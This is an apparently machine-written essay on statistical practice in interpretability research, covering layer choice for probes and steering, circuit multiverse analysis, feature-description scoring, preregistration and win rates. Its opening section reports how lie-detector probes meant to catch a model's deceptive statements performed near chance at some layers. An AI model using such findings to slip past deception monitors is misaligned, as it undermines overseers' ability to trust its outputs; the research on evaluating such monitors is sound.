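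The quality of a layer choice depends on the quality of the validation data used to make it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect from a model's activations whether it is making a false statement. They chose each probe's layer using data held out from its own training set, taking the earliest layer when several tied for the best score. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this gave layers 18 to 34 for most probes but layers 4 and 5 for two.

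The researchers trained the instruction probe on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They built the question probe from a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, answered once with yes and once with no. They also used a separate dataset of deceptive role-play to pick a later layer for both probes.

The main test uses true answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant and false ones it gives while playing characters such as a flat-earther. In a harder version, both answers follow the character's instructions, so a probe can't use the instructions to tell them apart. The scores are AUROCs.

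| Probe | Layer | How the researchers chose it | Main test | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 4 | Held-out training data | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Instruction probe | 22 | Role-play data | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Question probe | 5 | Held-out training data | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Question probe | 36 | Role-play data | 0.196 | 0.655 |

At the early layers, three of the four scores are close to chance. Von Klinski and colleagues don't explain why validation led to those layers. For the instruction probe, a likely reason is that the validation examples were too easy. An early layer may be able to separate them by the word "honest" or "dishonest" in the instruction, and if many layers score equally well, the tie rule selects the earliest one.

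Choosing layers with the role-play data gave the instruction probe a much better layer for the main test. But the question probe then ranked false answers above true ones most of the time, and neither probe did well on the harder version, so the choice of layer was only part of the problem. Validation data should resemble the cases the claim is about, and a held-out part of an easy training set often doesn't. Readers can see this because the researchers reported both sets of layers.

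Small validation sets also make the choice of layer noisy. Suppose two layers have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84 and make unrelated errors. With 100 validation examples, the team would pick the worse layer about 23% of the time. With 400 examples this falls to about 7%, and with 1,000 to about 1%. These figures overstate the risk for neighbouring layers, which tend to fail on the same examples and are therefore easier to rank.

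Jeon and colleagues ran into this problem on APAVA, which has 157 validation recordings. For one model, training appeared to improve the probe's score by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another, because validation scores were nearly tied and the runs selected different layers. A noisy choice doesn't inflate the result on average, but it can make a method look worse than it is. It also adds variation that a single run of the selection won't reveal. Repeating the split several times, as Ye and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on the split.

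### A disclosed choice that still biases the comparison

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that recover from steering partway through a reply. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began writing about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and returned to the question. It recovered this way in 3.8% of its replies, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models.

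The researchers aimed to steer every model at a relative depth of about 0.6 but used shallower layers in two of them.

| Model | Relative depth | Why this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | Gave clearer recoveries than the planned layer |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.48 | Gave more recoveries than the other layer tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | Close to the planned depth |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | Close to the planned depth |
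| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | Close to the planned depth |

McKenzie and colleagues disclose both choices and say that picking the 70B model's layer after seeing results could introduce bias. They add that they settled on that layer before their main ablation experiments. Readers need this information to judge the comparison.

Chance explains little of the 3.8% rate. It comes from 4,877 replies, so its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the rate was 5.0% on 20 new prompts from other subjects. The 70B model clearly recovers when steered at this layer.

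The comparison between models is weaker. The researchers suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation to correct itself. If they are right, the three smallest models had less chance to recover because they were steered later. Readers can learn about this problem from the disclosure, but not how large it is. The researchers could check directly by steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13, a relative depth of 0.41, or by reporting the 70B model's rate at the planned depth.

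### Rules that need no validation data

Some researchers have looked for a rule that picks the layer from the activations alone, without testing steering at any layer. Billa's logit-lens measurement could serve as one. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another for difference-of-means vectors. It puts all the coordinates on a common scale, then subtracts one activation from the other for each pair of contrasting examples. Each difference is a point, and the layer's score is the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the points. The rule picks the layer with the highest score, where the differences vary most from example to example.

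It isn't obvious why Nguyen and colleagues' rule should help. An older rule, LayerNavigator, prefers layers where the two groups of examples are well separated and the differences between them point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and separation can rank layers in opposite orders, but that doesn't show which order is better for steering, so the argument for their rule rests on their experiments.

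They tested it on six personality traits in five models, using about 700 pairs to build each vector and 100 other examples to score it. They also tried a variant that scales every difference to the same length, so only its direction matters. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the trait when they steered at one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
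|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The standard version beat a random layer in all five models, but only by 1.4 points on average, and the gain was tiny in the two largest Qwen models. The researchers also steered at two and three layers at once, for a total of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. The standard version scored higher in seven, lower in seven and tied in one, while the equal-length variant scored higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one.

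The choice of variant also changes how the rule compares with using validation data. Nguyen and colleagues compared the standard version with a selector that learns from trial steering runs on labelled prompts. The selector took about twice as long and averaged 81.3, while the standard version averaged 78.9. But the equal-length variant averages 81.5 over the same models and numbers of layers, almost entirely because it does much better on Qwen-3B. A team that picked its variant after seeing these scores would again be using the test data to choose, this time between variants instead of layers.

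A rule of this kind for choosing layers can't inflate a score if researchers fix every detail of it before seeing any results. It is most useful when labelled prompts are scarce or trial steering runs need too much compute. The evidence so far doesn't show that it picks better layers than validation does. A useful next test would run one fixed variant on new models and traits. Any such test should include a random layer and a fixed relative depth as baselines, because a complicated rule is worth using only if it clearly beats them.

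## How much conclusions depend on the analyst's settings

The layer is only one of many settings with several reasonable values. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that researchers who try several analyses and don't disclose them can make almost anything look significant. The team in the invented study could have analysed its replies in twelve ways. If the new method were no better than the baseline and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed exposing this flexibility through multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of settings. The term first covered only choices about preparing data, as *IPMAN* (2026) explains, but researchers now also use it for choices of statistical method.

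### One circuit, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this idea to circuits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to file documents describing each system's general logic, and a circuit could supply part of that description. But the description would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would have filed a different one.

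The study used GPT-2 small and the task of choosing the right name. Mahale took every option for each setting from published software.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7 |
| What replaces the value of a removed connection | 7 |
| How to alter the prompts | 4, for the five replacement methods that use altered prompts |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
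| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed that selects the prompts | 5 |

Replacement methods and altered prompts combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. With the other settings, this gives 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, or 52%, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine short statements, based on whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

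The flip rate is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − [sum over statements of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)],

where n is the number of analyses that lead to a given statement and N is the total. Suppose the team looks for a refusal circuit in Alder-8B with ten combinations of settings. Six point to late layers, three to middle layers and one to early layers. Then

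F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 36/90 = 0.60.

Of the 45 possible pairs of analyses, 27 disagree. With nine statements, the flip rate can't go much above 89%, its value when all nine are equally common.

| What the two analyses share | What the statement covers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Layers and size | 73.2% |
| The seed | Layers and size | 73.1% |
| The replacement method | Layers and size | 70.1% |
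| The metric | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| Nothing in particular | Layers only | 57.3% |
| The circuit's size | Layers and size | 27.5% |
| The circuit's size | Layers only | 27.1% |

The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and in early layers, came from 41% of the analyses. The next most common, that it is sparse and in late layers, came from 28%. Mahale suggests that a developer file a statement only if at least 80%, and preferably 90% or 95%, of defensible analyses agree on it.

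Agreeing on a metric would reduce disagreement among analysts more than agreeing on any other single setting, but they would still disagree more often than not. A standards body could easily miss the metric's importance if it looked at the circuits instead of the statements, because the metric explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the replacement method and the altered prompts together explained 79%.

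### How circuit size distorts the totals

Much of the 73.2% comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. The network has 32,491 connections, and 60% of the sampled circuits have either 10 or 10,000 of them. About 18% of all pairs combine one circuit of each size, and such pairs differ in size almost automatically. These size differences also reduce the overlap between circuits. The median pair shared 4% of its connections, but even a 10-connection circuit entirely inside a 10,000-connection one has an overlap of only 0.1%.

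The 27%, by contrast, understates how often conclusions flip for smaller circuits. Over a third of the sample consists of circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which touch so much of the network that they all led to the same statement. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate at a fixed size was between 34% and 58%. The average for these smaller circuits is about 45% by Mahale's formula, so two analysts who agreed on the size would still often disagree about the layers.

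Circuit size also reversed the comparison with random circuits. Mahale built random circuits with the same mix of sizes, and their flip rate was 67.7%, so the real circuits looked less stable than random ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always gives the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the real circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The real circuits were clearly more stable at sizes up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits were still more consistent, but only because they touch nearly every component, so a low flip rate is not evidence that a statement is right.

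Discarding analyses also changed the sample. Nearly every circuit passed on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit hurts performance, but only 22% passed on sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the threshold rule in advance and disclosed the imbalance, but the 73.2% still describes this mix of analyses.

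It also describes one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, which he had not run when the August 2026 version appeared. Larger models have more components, and he doesn't predict whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing, as in the earlier toy network with two copies of its input. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). A model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, and found 75 circuits.

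Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found in only one frequency band also helped in the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without changing the result. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that worked alike. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for the way the model appears to handle rare and common words separately.

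A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The copying experiment could have missed accuracy differences smaller than one to three percentage points, or differences between features inside a component.

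If Mahale's circuits were equally interchangeable, the flip rate would only measure which of several good descriptions an analyst happened to find. To check, he recorded which examples each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits gave matching verdicts (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

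If two circuits are each right on 70% of examples and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of examples by chance, and kappa is 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than circuits with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would.

This reply counts against the idea that all 7,561 circuits are equivalent, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing if the test is a choice between two names. Two circuits that guess would have a kappa of about zero because neither does the task. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, but they were right about 95% of the time, so they at least failed on different examples. Makou and colleagues, in contrast, chose thresholds that kept the circuits close to the full model's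 behaviour.

The two studies also differ in task, model and search method. A fair test would run the transfer and swapping experiments on those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well and are the same size. Until someone does this, a difference in wiring is weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms, and finding one working circuit gives little reason to think that no other would work.

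### Which choices drive scores for feature descriptions

Automated descriptions of autoencoder features also depend on settings. One language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature, and a second model scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Researchers use these scores to compare autoencoder designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) asked how much the scores depend on the design and how much on the way they are measured.

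They tested autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B with four metrics. Simulation checks whether the description predicts activity word by word, and detection checks whether it picks out the right texts. Fuzzing checks marked words within a text, and purity checks whether the feature's strongest activations all fit the described concept. For each metric they calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature),

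where the variance within a feature comes from changing one setting. A reliability near 1 means features keep their scores when the setting changes. Near 0, two scores for the same feature differ about as much as scores for two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
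| Random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. The design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variance on any metric. It reached 11% for detection on Apertus, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. Some of the effect of the text collection may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text.

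Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't safely attribute a difference in scores to the design if they used only one text collection and one draw. This is clearly right for individual features. For three of the four metrics, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. A team that picks a feature to steer with because it scored well may therefore have picked one that scored well by chance.

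The argument is weaker for averages, because random noise in each feature's score mostly cancels out over a few hundred features. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, and it was on simulation. With 250 features per design, the standard error would be about 0.09, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same two designs scored almost the same on fuzzing and purity, and averaging over features doesn't stop the result from depending on the metric. It also doesn't correct for differences between the texts two papers use. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections.

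The researchers recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing results. They advise caution if reliability is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. A paper should also report the text collection, how it selected examples, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. The study kept the scoring model and the layer fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary with either.

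### A result that appeared in none of eight combinations

A method section can leave so many choices open that a replication has to test several versions of the analysis. Han and colleagues (2026) introduced *DiffHeads*, a method that ranks attention heads by how much they contribute to biased replies and switches off those that contribute most. They reported that these heads were concentrated in late layers. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tried to reproduce this finding on a Qwen and a Llama model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The original description did not specify how to build the reference direction for scoring heads, so he tried two interpretations. He also used two versions of the rules for labeling a reply as fair or unfair.

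None of the eight combinations of model, reading and labelling rules showed the concentration of bias-related heads in late layers. In seven, the heads were earlier than chance would predict. But that pattern depended partly on the reading, and under one reading Qwen's heads were spread about evenly. The multiverse analysis therefore supports "not concentrated in late layers" much better than "concentrated in early layers", two conclusions that a single analysis could not have distinguished.

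Alam used 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and ran compressed versions of the models. He acknowledges that these differences could have hidden the effect, or that the original code might follow a third reading. Still, his repeated measurements had a reliability above 0.95, and his procedure did find heads whose removal made the models stop refusing to stereotype.

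One of his ablations shows why the plan should include a rule for exclusions. Switching off one set of heads in Llama appeared to cut the rate of unfair replies by almost 13 percentage points. But 31% of the replies no longer made enough sense to classify, well above his 20% limit, so he excluded the result. Without that limit, he could have reported that the ablation made the model fairer when it had damaged the model.

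### What preregistration fixes and what it can't

A preregistration fixes the plan, so a researcher can't choose among analyses by looking at their results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment. Most of the template also suits work on models' internals. Researchers who use it give the exact model versions and full prompts, name the main outcome and the test, and set the rules for excluding data. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. If later steps depend on early results, they state the rule in advance, such as using harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

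In her own simulation, she tested in 2,430 ways whether an irrelevant number shifts a language model's estimates towards it. Depending on the settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Without such a plan, a researcher could have picked three models that all showed the effect and presented them as a test of robustness.

Writing down predictions before a test also makes it hard to reinterpret a surprising result. In Qwen, Alam's head scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure of reply length, and several further checks also suggested that the heads tracked length. Before testing this directly, he wrote down four predictions that would hold if they did. He then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Two predictions failed, and length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief replies. He reported the failures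 and dropped the explanation.

Preregistration can't fix a bad measure. A team could register a plan to probe a model for sentiment, follow it exactly and still be misled if the plan has no random-weights null. Preregistration also can't show that the chosen settings are typical of the alternatives. And it relies on researchers to disclose what they ran before registering, because someone can explore for months and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro argues that a record at least makes such deception riskier.

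The date a plan was frozen also needs independent evidence. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) discloses that the only record of when its plan was frozen is in a private repository. The paper prints a hash, a code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Readers who get a copy of the plan can use the hash to check that it is the same file, but they have to trust the researchers about the date, which a public registry would let them verify.

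Vaccaro cites evidence from psychology that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't.

### How to log deviations

Plans often need to change, and a change does little harm if readers can see when and why the researchers made it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models trained on fluid flow, reports one amendment across three preregistrations, made seven minutes after the original plan, following two short trial runs and before any evaluation. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, so a broken measurement can't later count as a success. Mahale logged changes in a file he could only add to, noting whether he had decided each one before or after seeing the affected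 result. He also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome.

The team in the invented study might keep a log like this.

| Date | Change | Reason | Affected results already seen? | New method's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Removed nine duplicate refusal prompts | Copying error | No | Not yet known |
| 11 May | Doubled the maximum length of replies | Replies broke off mid-sentence | Yes, for Alder-2B | 7 of 12 before, 7 of 12 after |
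| 19 May | Replaced the model that scores replies | Its developer withdrew the old one | Yes, for all models | 7 of 12 before, 8 of 12 after |

The last column matters most for changes made after the team saw results. The team had to switch scoring models, but readers should know that the switch also added a win for the new method.

### When a multiverse is the better tool

A preregistered plan works best when researchers have a good reason to prefer one analysis. If several are equally defensible, registering one only makes an arbitrary choice in advance, and a multiverse is more informative. A multiverse is also better when the data are already public or the researchers have seen the results, because they can no longer claim to have chosen the analysis blind. The two also combine well. Mahale preregistered his whole grid, and Vaccaro recommends this for claims about robustness, along with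 a rule fixed in advance for summarising the results.

Adding analyses doesn't always make a multiverse better. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no single correct multiverse. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses from social science. In one, a result well known for being unstable was unstable because of analyses that no defensible causal assumptions supported. The paper recommends including only analyses that someone is prepared to defend, and reporting how much of the disagreement among results comes from different assumptions about the world.

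Any summary also depends on which analyses the team includes. Suppose the new steering method does better in nine of the team's twelve analyses. It does better in all six that count replies showing the concept, but in only three of the six that also require fluent text. The overall 75% would change if the team added more versions of either metric. The method's advantage is doubtful once fluency counts, so the team should report results separately for each setting that matters. It also shouldn't calculate a p-value by treating the twelve analyses as independent observations, because they all use the same replies.

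### Shared guidelines and the burden on exploratory work

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to agree on how to check such choices. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

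One proposal is an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. In an invented example that illustrates the proposal, auditors check a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. They find no problems with the prompts, baselines or replication, but the study scored components only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, and the main claim fails.

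The proposal is untested because the platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues address the worry that standards could restrict new methods or come too early in a fast-moving field. They want only minimal requirements that can be revised, and argue that basic techniques such as steering and activation patching will last long enough to justify these requirements. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

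The extra work is a serious objection, especially for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for. Preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Multiverses also take computing power. Makou and colleagues' search for 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten per circuit. At that rate, testing a hundred combinations of settings on a single task would take about a thousand hours. A team could first vary the settings on a small model with a faster search method, then vary only the influential ones on the large model. This approach assumes that the same settings matter in both.

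These concerns don't justify requiring a fixed plan for exploration. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label exploratory results as exploratory and register a separate test if they want to confirm one. Someone who has spent two weeks looking through the features of Birch-7B can report an odd one without a multiverse analysis or a preregistration, as long as they report roughly how many features they looked at. To then claim that the feature controls refusal, they need new prompts, a plan written before the test and a check on the few settings most likely to change the answer, starting with the metric.

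## How to report the share of trials a method wins

Many papers summarize their trials with a win rate, like the 58% in the invented study. A win rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how independent the trials were, how large the wins were, or whether the baseline was fair. One independent researcher's study is a good example because he published detailed corrections to his first version.

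### A probe that won 341 of 493 trials

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, looks for the best layer from which to take a concept's direction. He released the first version in May 2026 and a heavily revised second version in August. The second covers 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, negation and deception, in 29 models from eight families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

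1. Run about 250 pairs of passages through the model. One passage in each pair expresses the concept, and the other covers the same topic without it.
2. At every layer, calculate the difference-of-means direction and a separation score, which is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups.
3. Plot the score against depth and cut the curve at its low points, so that each peak has its own zone of layers.
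4. Find the first layer after a zone ends, which Henry calls the handoff layer.

Henry waits for the end of the zone because the direction turns a lot inside it. The directions at the start and end of a zone have an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Sampling noise explains little of this. In seven control models, two estimates of the same direction from different halves of the data had a similarity of about 0.97, though he measured this only at the peak, where the estimates are least noisy.

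The baseline is the layer where separation peaks, a common choice. To compare the two, Henry removes the concept's direction from the activations. If h is an activation and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

He then measures how much separation between activations is left at the model's final layer. The handoff layer wins the trial if less is left than after the same operation at the peak. It won 341 of 493 trials, or 69.2%. The trials only measure activations, and Henry hasn't yet tested at scale whether the operation changes what the models write.

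### Why 493 trials count as fewer than 100

If the trials were independent and the two layers equally good, the win rate would have a standard error of 0.5/√493, or 2.25 percentage points. A rate of 69.2% would then be 8.5 standard errors above 50%, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁷. When Henry instead calculated one win rate per model and tested the 29 rates, the p-value was 0.00134.

The second figure is much more believable, because the 17 trials in one model share its weights, depth and any oddities. The handoff layer won all 17 trials in Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-1.4B and the two largest GPT-2 models, but only one of 17 in each of the two smallest GPT-2 models. If every trial were independent and had a 69% chance of a win, about 95% of models would have between 8 and 15 wins.

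The survey formula used earlier for models from one family also works for trials within one model. It divides the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of trials per model and r is the correlation between two trials in the same model. With m = 17 and an assumed r of 0.3, the design effect is 5.8, so 493 trials carry the information of about 85. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.8, or 2.4, and the result is 3.5 standard errors from 50% instead of 8.5.

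A team doesn't have to assume r, because it can estimate it from the per-model results. If p is the overall win rate, then

variance of wins per model = m × p(1 − p) × design effect.

Henry gives every model's wins for another comparison, described below, with 263 wins in 493 trials. The 29 win counts have a variance of 28.4, compared with 4.2 if the trials were independent. The design effect is therefore about 6.7, so r is about 0.36 and the 493 trials are equivalent to 73 independent trials. For the comparison with the peak layer, the model rates quoted in different parts of the paper imply that r is about a third or higher, so those 493 trials are equivalent to fewer than 80 independent trials. The 95% interval for the win rate in that comparison would be 65% to 73% if the trials were independent, but at least as wide as 58% to 80% when calculated from the model rates.

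Even that interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes the models are unrelated, and eight of the 29 are Pythias. It also doesn't account for the models all being tested on the same concepts, so bad examples for one concept affect 29 trials at once. Language models from five companies wrote Henry's passages, and he kept a pair only if every model that contributed to it agreed on the label. A later correction to the labels left "exfiltration" (the unauthorised transfer of data) with 249 pairs instead of 250. He suspects that "deception" needs a similar audit, because even classifiers with more parameters than training examples couldn't fully separate its passages.

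The strength of the evidence depended much more on the number of models than on the number of trials. The test over models gave p = 0.15 with 16 models, 0.010 with 23 and 0.00134 with 29. Readers should know whether earlier results prompted each expansion, because adding models until a test succeeds produces false positives. It would hardly matter here, because multiplying the last p-value by three to correct for three looks at the data still gives only 0.004.

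Related papers can make the evidence look stronger in a similar way. A companion paper by Henry also removes concept directions at the handoff layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) lists the data behind each paper, and the companion used 28 models and 17 concepts from the same research programme. After exclusions, each paper lists 25 models, and 23 of them appear in both. A reviewer who took the companion for a replication and pooled the two papers' results would count most of the data twice.

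### What a matched baseline did to the result

The handoff layer can never come before the peak, which gives it an advantage unrelated to whether the direction has stopped turning. Separation is measured at the end of the network, so a late ablation may reduce it more only because fewer layers remain to rebuild it. To distinguish the two explanations, Henry needed a control layer at the same depth, chosen without looking at where the direction settled.

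Henry's first control appeared to rule out depth as the explanation, because the method won 88% of trials against it. But the control was badly matched, since it removed the direction at only one layer, close in depth to the shallowest layer the method used. A concept usually has several zones, and the method removed the direction after each one, at 2.57 layers on average. In version 2, Henry used as many layers for the control as for the method and matched each one for depth. The method's win rate fell to 53.3% (p = 0.456).

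| What the handoff layers competed against | Trials | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, matched to the shallowest handoff | 382 | 94.5% |
| Randomly placed blocks of layers of equal width | 221, in 13 models | 76.5% |
| The peak layer | 493 | 69.2% |
| As many layers, each matched for depth | 493 | 53.3% |

Every row shows the same method on somewhat different trials, and a paper that reported only one of these rates could support almost any verdict. A fair baseline should match the new method in everything except the feature under test. Here, it should change the same number of layers at the same depth. In other studies, it might need the same tuning budget or amount of training data.

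Henry concludes that the advantage over the peak is mostly an effect of depth, and he withdraws the claim that the handoff layer is a special place to intervene. This is the simplest reading of the evidence, but settling could still make a difference. With the equivalent of 73 trials, the 95% interval around 53.3% runs from about 42% to 65%. In most trials, at least one control layer also fell inside a zone, so the control wasn't always a layer from the settled part of the network.

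Grouping Henry's results by family shows how little the 53.3% describes any particular model.

| Family | Models | Wins against the depth-matched control | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 | 48 of 51 | 94% |
| Pythia | 8 | 96 of 136 | 71% |
| OPT | 5 | 58 of 85 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 41 of 85 | 48% |
| Mistral | 1 | 4 of 17 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 13 of 68 | 19% |
| Phi | 1 | 2 of 17 | 12% |
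| Gemma 2 | 2 | 1 of 34 | 3% |

If each model family counts equally, the average win rate is 42%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 70% based on the eight families. The overall rate is higher mainly because the study includes so many Pythia models.

Some of the low rates may reflect failed measurements. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, removing the direction at the handoff layer often increased the separation. In Gemma-2-2B, two halves of the data gave directions with a similarity of only 0.76, so 250 pairs were too few to estimate the direction reliably. Henry ran two tests on each of four exclusion choices: two defensible lists of excluded models, the two lists combined, and no exclusions. One of the eight p-values was below 0.05. He reports all eight and claims no effect, which is right when a result depends on the exclusions.

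### How much each win was worth

A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a win by 40 points. A method that wins 60% of its trials by one point and loses the other 40% by five is 1.4 points worse on average, but readers can't detect this from the win rate.

Henry's first version, with 23 models and 391 trials, included the sizes. Where the handoff layer won, it left 20.4 percentage points less separation than the peak layer did. Where it didn't win, it left 16.9 points more. It won 66.2% of the trials, so the average gain was

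0.662 × 20.4 − 0.338 × 16.9 = 7.8 points.

With wins and losses of these sizes, the method would gain on average at any win rate above about 45%. The win rate therefore correctly showed the direction of the effect, but the 7.8 points are more useful to someone deciding whether to switch.

Averages have the opposite weakness, because a few extreme trials can dominate them. Against the depth-matched control, the method won slightly more than half of its trials but did 5.7 points worse on average. GPT-2 medium averaged −145 points, and the smallest GPT-2 averaged −73. Without those two models, the mean was +1.9 points. When the win rate and the mean disagree, a paper should report both and show which models are responsible.

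A win rate is least informative when both methods are close to the maximum score. Henry compared difference of means with logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, on 102 pairings of a model and a concept. Logistic regression scored higher in 84 and tied in 17, but the median gap was only 0.008 on the AUROC scale, where 1 is perfect. In the 54 pairings where difference of means already scored at least 0.99, training added 0.002. In the 22 where it scored below 0.95, training added 0.119. In practice, a probe is worth training when the simple method does badly, which the count of 84 wins does not show.

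Ratios can also mislead. Version 1 reported that removing the concept's direction reduced separation 377 times as much as removing a random direction did. But a random direction accounts for roughly 1/d of an activation with d dimensions, so wider models automatically get higher ratios. Version 2 no longer treats the ratio as a measure of effect and instead gives the two reductions, 66.3% and 0.07%, which readers can compare across models.

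### A subgroup difference that disappeared

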